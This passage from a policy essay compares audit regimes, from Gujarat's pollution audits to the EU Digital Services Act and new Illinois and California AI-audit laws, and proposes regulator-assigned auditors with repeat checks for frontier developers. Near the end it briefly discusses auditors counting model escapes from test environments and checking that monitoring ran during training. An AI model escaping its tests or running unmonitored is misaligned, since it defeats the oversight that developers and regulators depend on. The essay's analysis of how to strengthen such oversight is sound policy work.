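The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more can still invent the readings. Repeat readings achieve less if auditors still win business through a reputation for leniency, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

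### Auditing a vague duty

Repeat readings worked in Gujarat because a second person could measure the same chimney. Auditors have a harder task under the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022. Every year, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks their services pose, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

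An independent auditor then gives an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative, on whether the company has complied. The company selects and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the company related advice in the previous year. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

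The Act does not define "effective". If a platform promised to show teenagers fewer videos about self-harm, one audit firm might check whether it built the filter it described and kept it running. A second might check whether teenagers now see fewer such videos, and a third might compare the filter with those of rival platforms. The three firms could reach different opinions in good faith, and a repeat audit would show that they disagreed but not which of them was wrong.

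A vague standard also makes it easier for a company that chooses its own auditor to get a good report. A factory owner in Gujarat who wanted one had to find an auditor willing to lie, whereas a platform company can hire a firm that sincerely holds a convenient view of what "effective" means.

The European Commission's first fine under the Act rested on narrower duties. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million for selling a blue tick that misled users about whose identity X had checked, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data. The Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier and was also examining how X managed the risks of illegal content and manipulation, but the fine did not cover those matters. An official can test an archive by searching it, but needs a much longer argument to prove that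 a company's measures against manipulation were unreasonable.

A regulator can still build a case on a broad duty to assess risk. In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Temu, an online marketplace, had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. It said Temu had relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. The Commission also had evidence from a mystery-shopping exercise, in which shoppers found unsafe baby toys and small electronics. As with Gujarat's repeat readings, the regulator did not have to rely on an auditor the company had chosen.

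### Illinois will require audits

Illinois has passed the first American law that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely copies California's SB 53, including its size thresholds and its duty to publish and follow a safety framework. From January 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year.

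The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

These independence rules resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat, and in some ways they are weaker. The audit clause does not require auditors to hold a state certificate, limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor, or provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's work. An audit firm with three frontier clients would lose a third of its frontier audit business if one left. Reputation matters more here than it did for small Gujarati firms, since a careless audit of a famous company could ruin the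 auditor, but that threat is weak if nobody is likely to discover the carelessness.

Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and limit their note-taking. These precautions are reasonable when a leak could help an attacker, but they make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding later. The Act does not explicitly give auditors the right to run their own tests on a model.

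Auditors mostly apply the developer's own standard. Illinois, like California, sets no minimum level of safety, so an auditor could truthfully give a clean report to a developer that had kept weak promises. In its client briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley expects audits to go further and involve showing that safeguards work. An auditor might read the clause on internal controls that way, but a more cautious one could check only whether the right people had followed the right procedures.

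Even an audit of procedures could settle some disputes. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide whether the company's framework required extra safeguards for every model with a High cyber rating. The public would then have had an interpretation other than OpenAI's, though from a firm OpenAI had picked.

Surprisingly, the audit covers compliance with the Act's section on frameworks but not the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is in another section. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor may look at reporting indirectly, but checking the incident log directly would be more useful. The Illinois legislature seems to have seen the value of such a check elsewhere in the Act. It will let developers follow a future federal law instead only if, among other conditions, that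 law requires independent audits of incident reporting.

Developers in Illinois also control what others see of the audit. A developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions, although it must describe and justify them and keep the full text. In Gujarat, auditors reported to the regulator as well as to the plant.

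Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. A developer that takes this advice will probably prefer an auditor who is cautious about what it puts in writing.

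### California will approve auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires a frontier developer to be audited.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. An applicant must show its expertise and propose the tests and methods it would use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending organisations that mislead it, hide conflicts of interest or have poor cybersecurity. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a voluntary framework.

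The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. According to a summary of the bill on CalMatters, an auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in its audit, or audit a company in which it has an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not punish employees for whistleblowing. Auditors who break these rules can lose their registration and be referred to the Attorney General. The ban on job negotiations is well suited to frontier AI, where a developer can offer an auditor's best engineer a much larger salary.

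A developer might volunteer for an audit under SB 813 because it could help in a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the fact that the system was audited to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. Developers can therefore benefit from an audit, especially a favourable one. SB 813 does not require them to publish the results, so a developer could withhold a critical verification report, just as some employers in New York City withheld bias audits they had paid for.

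California will approve auditors but does not require audits. A developer could hire one of these approved organisations for the audit that Illinois requires. Illinois does not license auditors, but it could make the use of a California-approved one compulsory by amending a sentence or two of its law. The developer would still choose which approved organisation to hire.

This table compares the arrangements that have a basis in law or, in Gujarat's case, a regulator's backing.

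| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Access | Standard | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Three scheduled visits a year | Exact pollution limits | Factory and regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | The same visits, plus unannounced repeat readings | The same limits | Factory and regulator |
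| Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | Relevant data and premises | The Act's duties, some exact and some broad | Regulators, and the public in redacted form |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | State and public, normally in redacted form |
| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | No terms set by the law | Methods the auditor proposes when it seeks state approval | Developer, unless it discloses the result |

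### Private regulators with a public licence

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a more ambitious scheme in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company in a regulated field would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could write detailed rules, monitor the company and fine it. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then also affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic.

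They give the example of self-driving cars, for which the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator could then require access to data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it caused a crash. If the regulator's clients had too many accidents, it could lose its licence. Car makers could switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency.

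Hadfield and Clark think that governments will struggle to hire enough good engineers and have little incentive to invent new ways of monitoring AI. Private regulators could profit from such inventions. Hadfield and Clark also object that industry standards leave engineers to decide how much risk the public should accept. Under the scheme, elected governments would decide this, and private firms would only work out how to implement the decision.

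The obvious objection is that companies that can choose their regulator will prefer a lenient one, and a private regulator that needs clients may help them cheat. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger of capture and discuss two earlier failures. Credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the financial crisis of 2008, and America's aviation regulator lacked the money to oversee safety work properly before two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They answer that the government must measure the results and be ready to withdraw licences.

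The Gujarat experiment gives some support to both sides. Under the old system, the state could withdraw auditors' certificates, but many auditors still filed false reports because nobody routinely repeated their measurements. They became far more honest under a system that included repeat measurements, as Hadfield and Clark would predict. But that system also stopped factories from choosing their auditors, whereas a regulatory market deliberately lets companies choose their regulators. The experiment therefore does not show that government checks would be enough when companies can switch to a more lenient regulator.

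The scheme also suits frontier AI poorly for two reasons. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government supervising five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies, but there are so few frontier developers that supervising their regulators instead would save little. They also concede that a field with two or three companies could not support competing regulators.

The second difficulty is finding an outcome to measure. A government can count car accidents, but it cannot wait for AI catastrophes to find out which private regulator was too lenient. Secret hacking exercises could provide a measure for cyber risks, but for loss of control the government would have to judge a regulator's work by reading its arguments.

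ARI, the advocacy group that wants federal minimum standards, says that no healthy market for independent verifiers exists today and that government examiners should do all the work at first. Private verifiers could join later, one type of risk at a time, once an official had certified that enough of them were available. At that stage, the government and a verifier of the developer's choice would both examine the developer. Eventually, each risk would have two private verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

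The last arrangement is a clever compromise because the government could compare the reports of verifiers that developers chose with those of assigned ones, and investigate if the chosen verifiers were consistently more lenient. ARI would also let verifiers judge only whether a developer follows its framework. Government officials would always decide whether the framework is good enough, since that is the question on which a company would gain most from finding an auditor who agrees with it.

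### What the developers have offered

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that they committed their companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

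The accord is voluntary, so a signatory can legally pick a friendly auditor, narrow the questions or drop the audit. Anthropic's deleted pledge to pause training shows that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes burdensome. An external auditor could still help a board that wants to know the truth, but the directors would need to hire the auditor themselves and receive the report before it goes to the executives whose work it covers.

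Some developers are also letting outsiders work inside the company for a time as embedded evaluators, who can see how staff test a model and ask about things that no document mentions. But OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce does not include checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An Illinois auditor will have to check that, but may never watch a model being tested. Someone with both an embedded evaluator's access and an auditor's legal duty would be much more useful than either.

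Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a joint standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which thezvi reports they hope to form by early 2027. As long as auditors compare each developer with its own framework, readers can't tell from a clean report how one company compares with another. A common standard that required every developer to pass the same tests would solve this problem and give auditors something closer to Gujarat's pollution limit.

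But three of the companies under audit would help to write the standard. Hadfield and Clark make a similar complaint about international standards bodies, whose technical committees consist mostly of employees of the companies that will use the standards. California and Illinois both require developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so a standard that three leading developers had agreed on could quickly become the normal way to satisfy the law, even for companies that had not joined voluntarily. This would be a gain if the standard were demanding, but courts and auditors might also come to accept a lax one, much as judges came to accept the equal-opportunity offices that Edelman studied.

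### Borrowing from Gujarat

A legislature could adapt the Gujarat reform to frontier developers without changing any of their safety duties. Developers would pay a levy into a public fund. The regulator would assign auditors from an approved list, pay them a fixed fee and send a second team to repeat part of the auditors' work. The levy would have precedents. Cooley notes that New York and Illinois already charge large developers to help fund the administration of their laws.

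The cost would be modest. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were ten developers, each audit cost $3 million and repeating its most important parts cost another $1.5 million. The scheme would cost $45 million a year, or $4.5 million per developer. That is 0.9 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois audit duty would cover, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. It would make sense to repeat part of every audit, because repeating a random fifth of them, as in Gujarat, would cover only two developers a year and leave most auditors unchecked.

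The second team could recheck many things that matter for safety. It could rerun a sample of the hacking tests, count escapes from test environments in the original logs, or check whether monitoring was on during every training run that required it. An auditor who reported three escapes when the logs showed eighty would have to explain the difference. These checks work even when the underlying duty is procedural, provided the developer must keep records that others can count.

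Repeat checks would be less useful for judgements such as whether a safeguard is "sufficiently robust". Two honest teams might disagree, and paying auditors to match the second team would encourage them to guess its opinion instead of forming their own. For these questions, the regulator could still assign the auditors, so that developers could not choose ones likely to interpret the standard in their favour, and could ask both teams to publish their reasons. The European Code lets the developer choose outside evaluators, so it would need to be changed to have the regulator assign them.

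The hardest part would be finding enough auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were available for fewer than 500 plants, and their work required ordinary laboratory skills. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and many of their staff may have worked for a developer or hope to work for one. If only three firms were qualified and two of them already advised the company due for an audit, the regulator would have only one firm left to assign, and the assignment could not be random.
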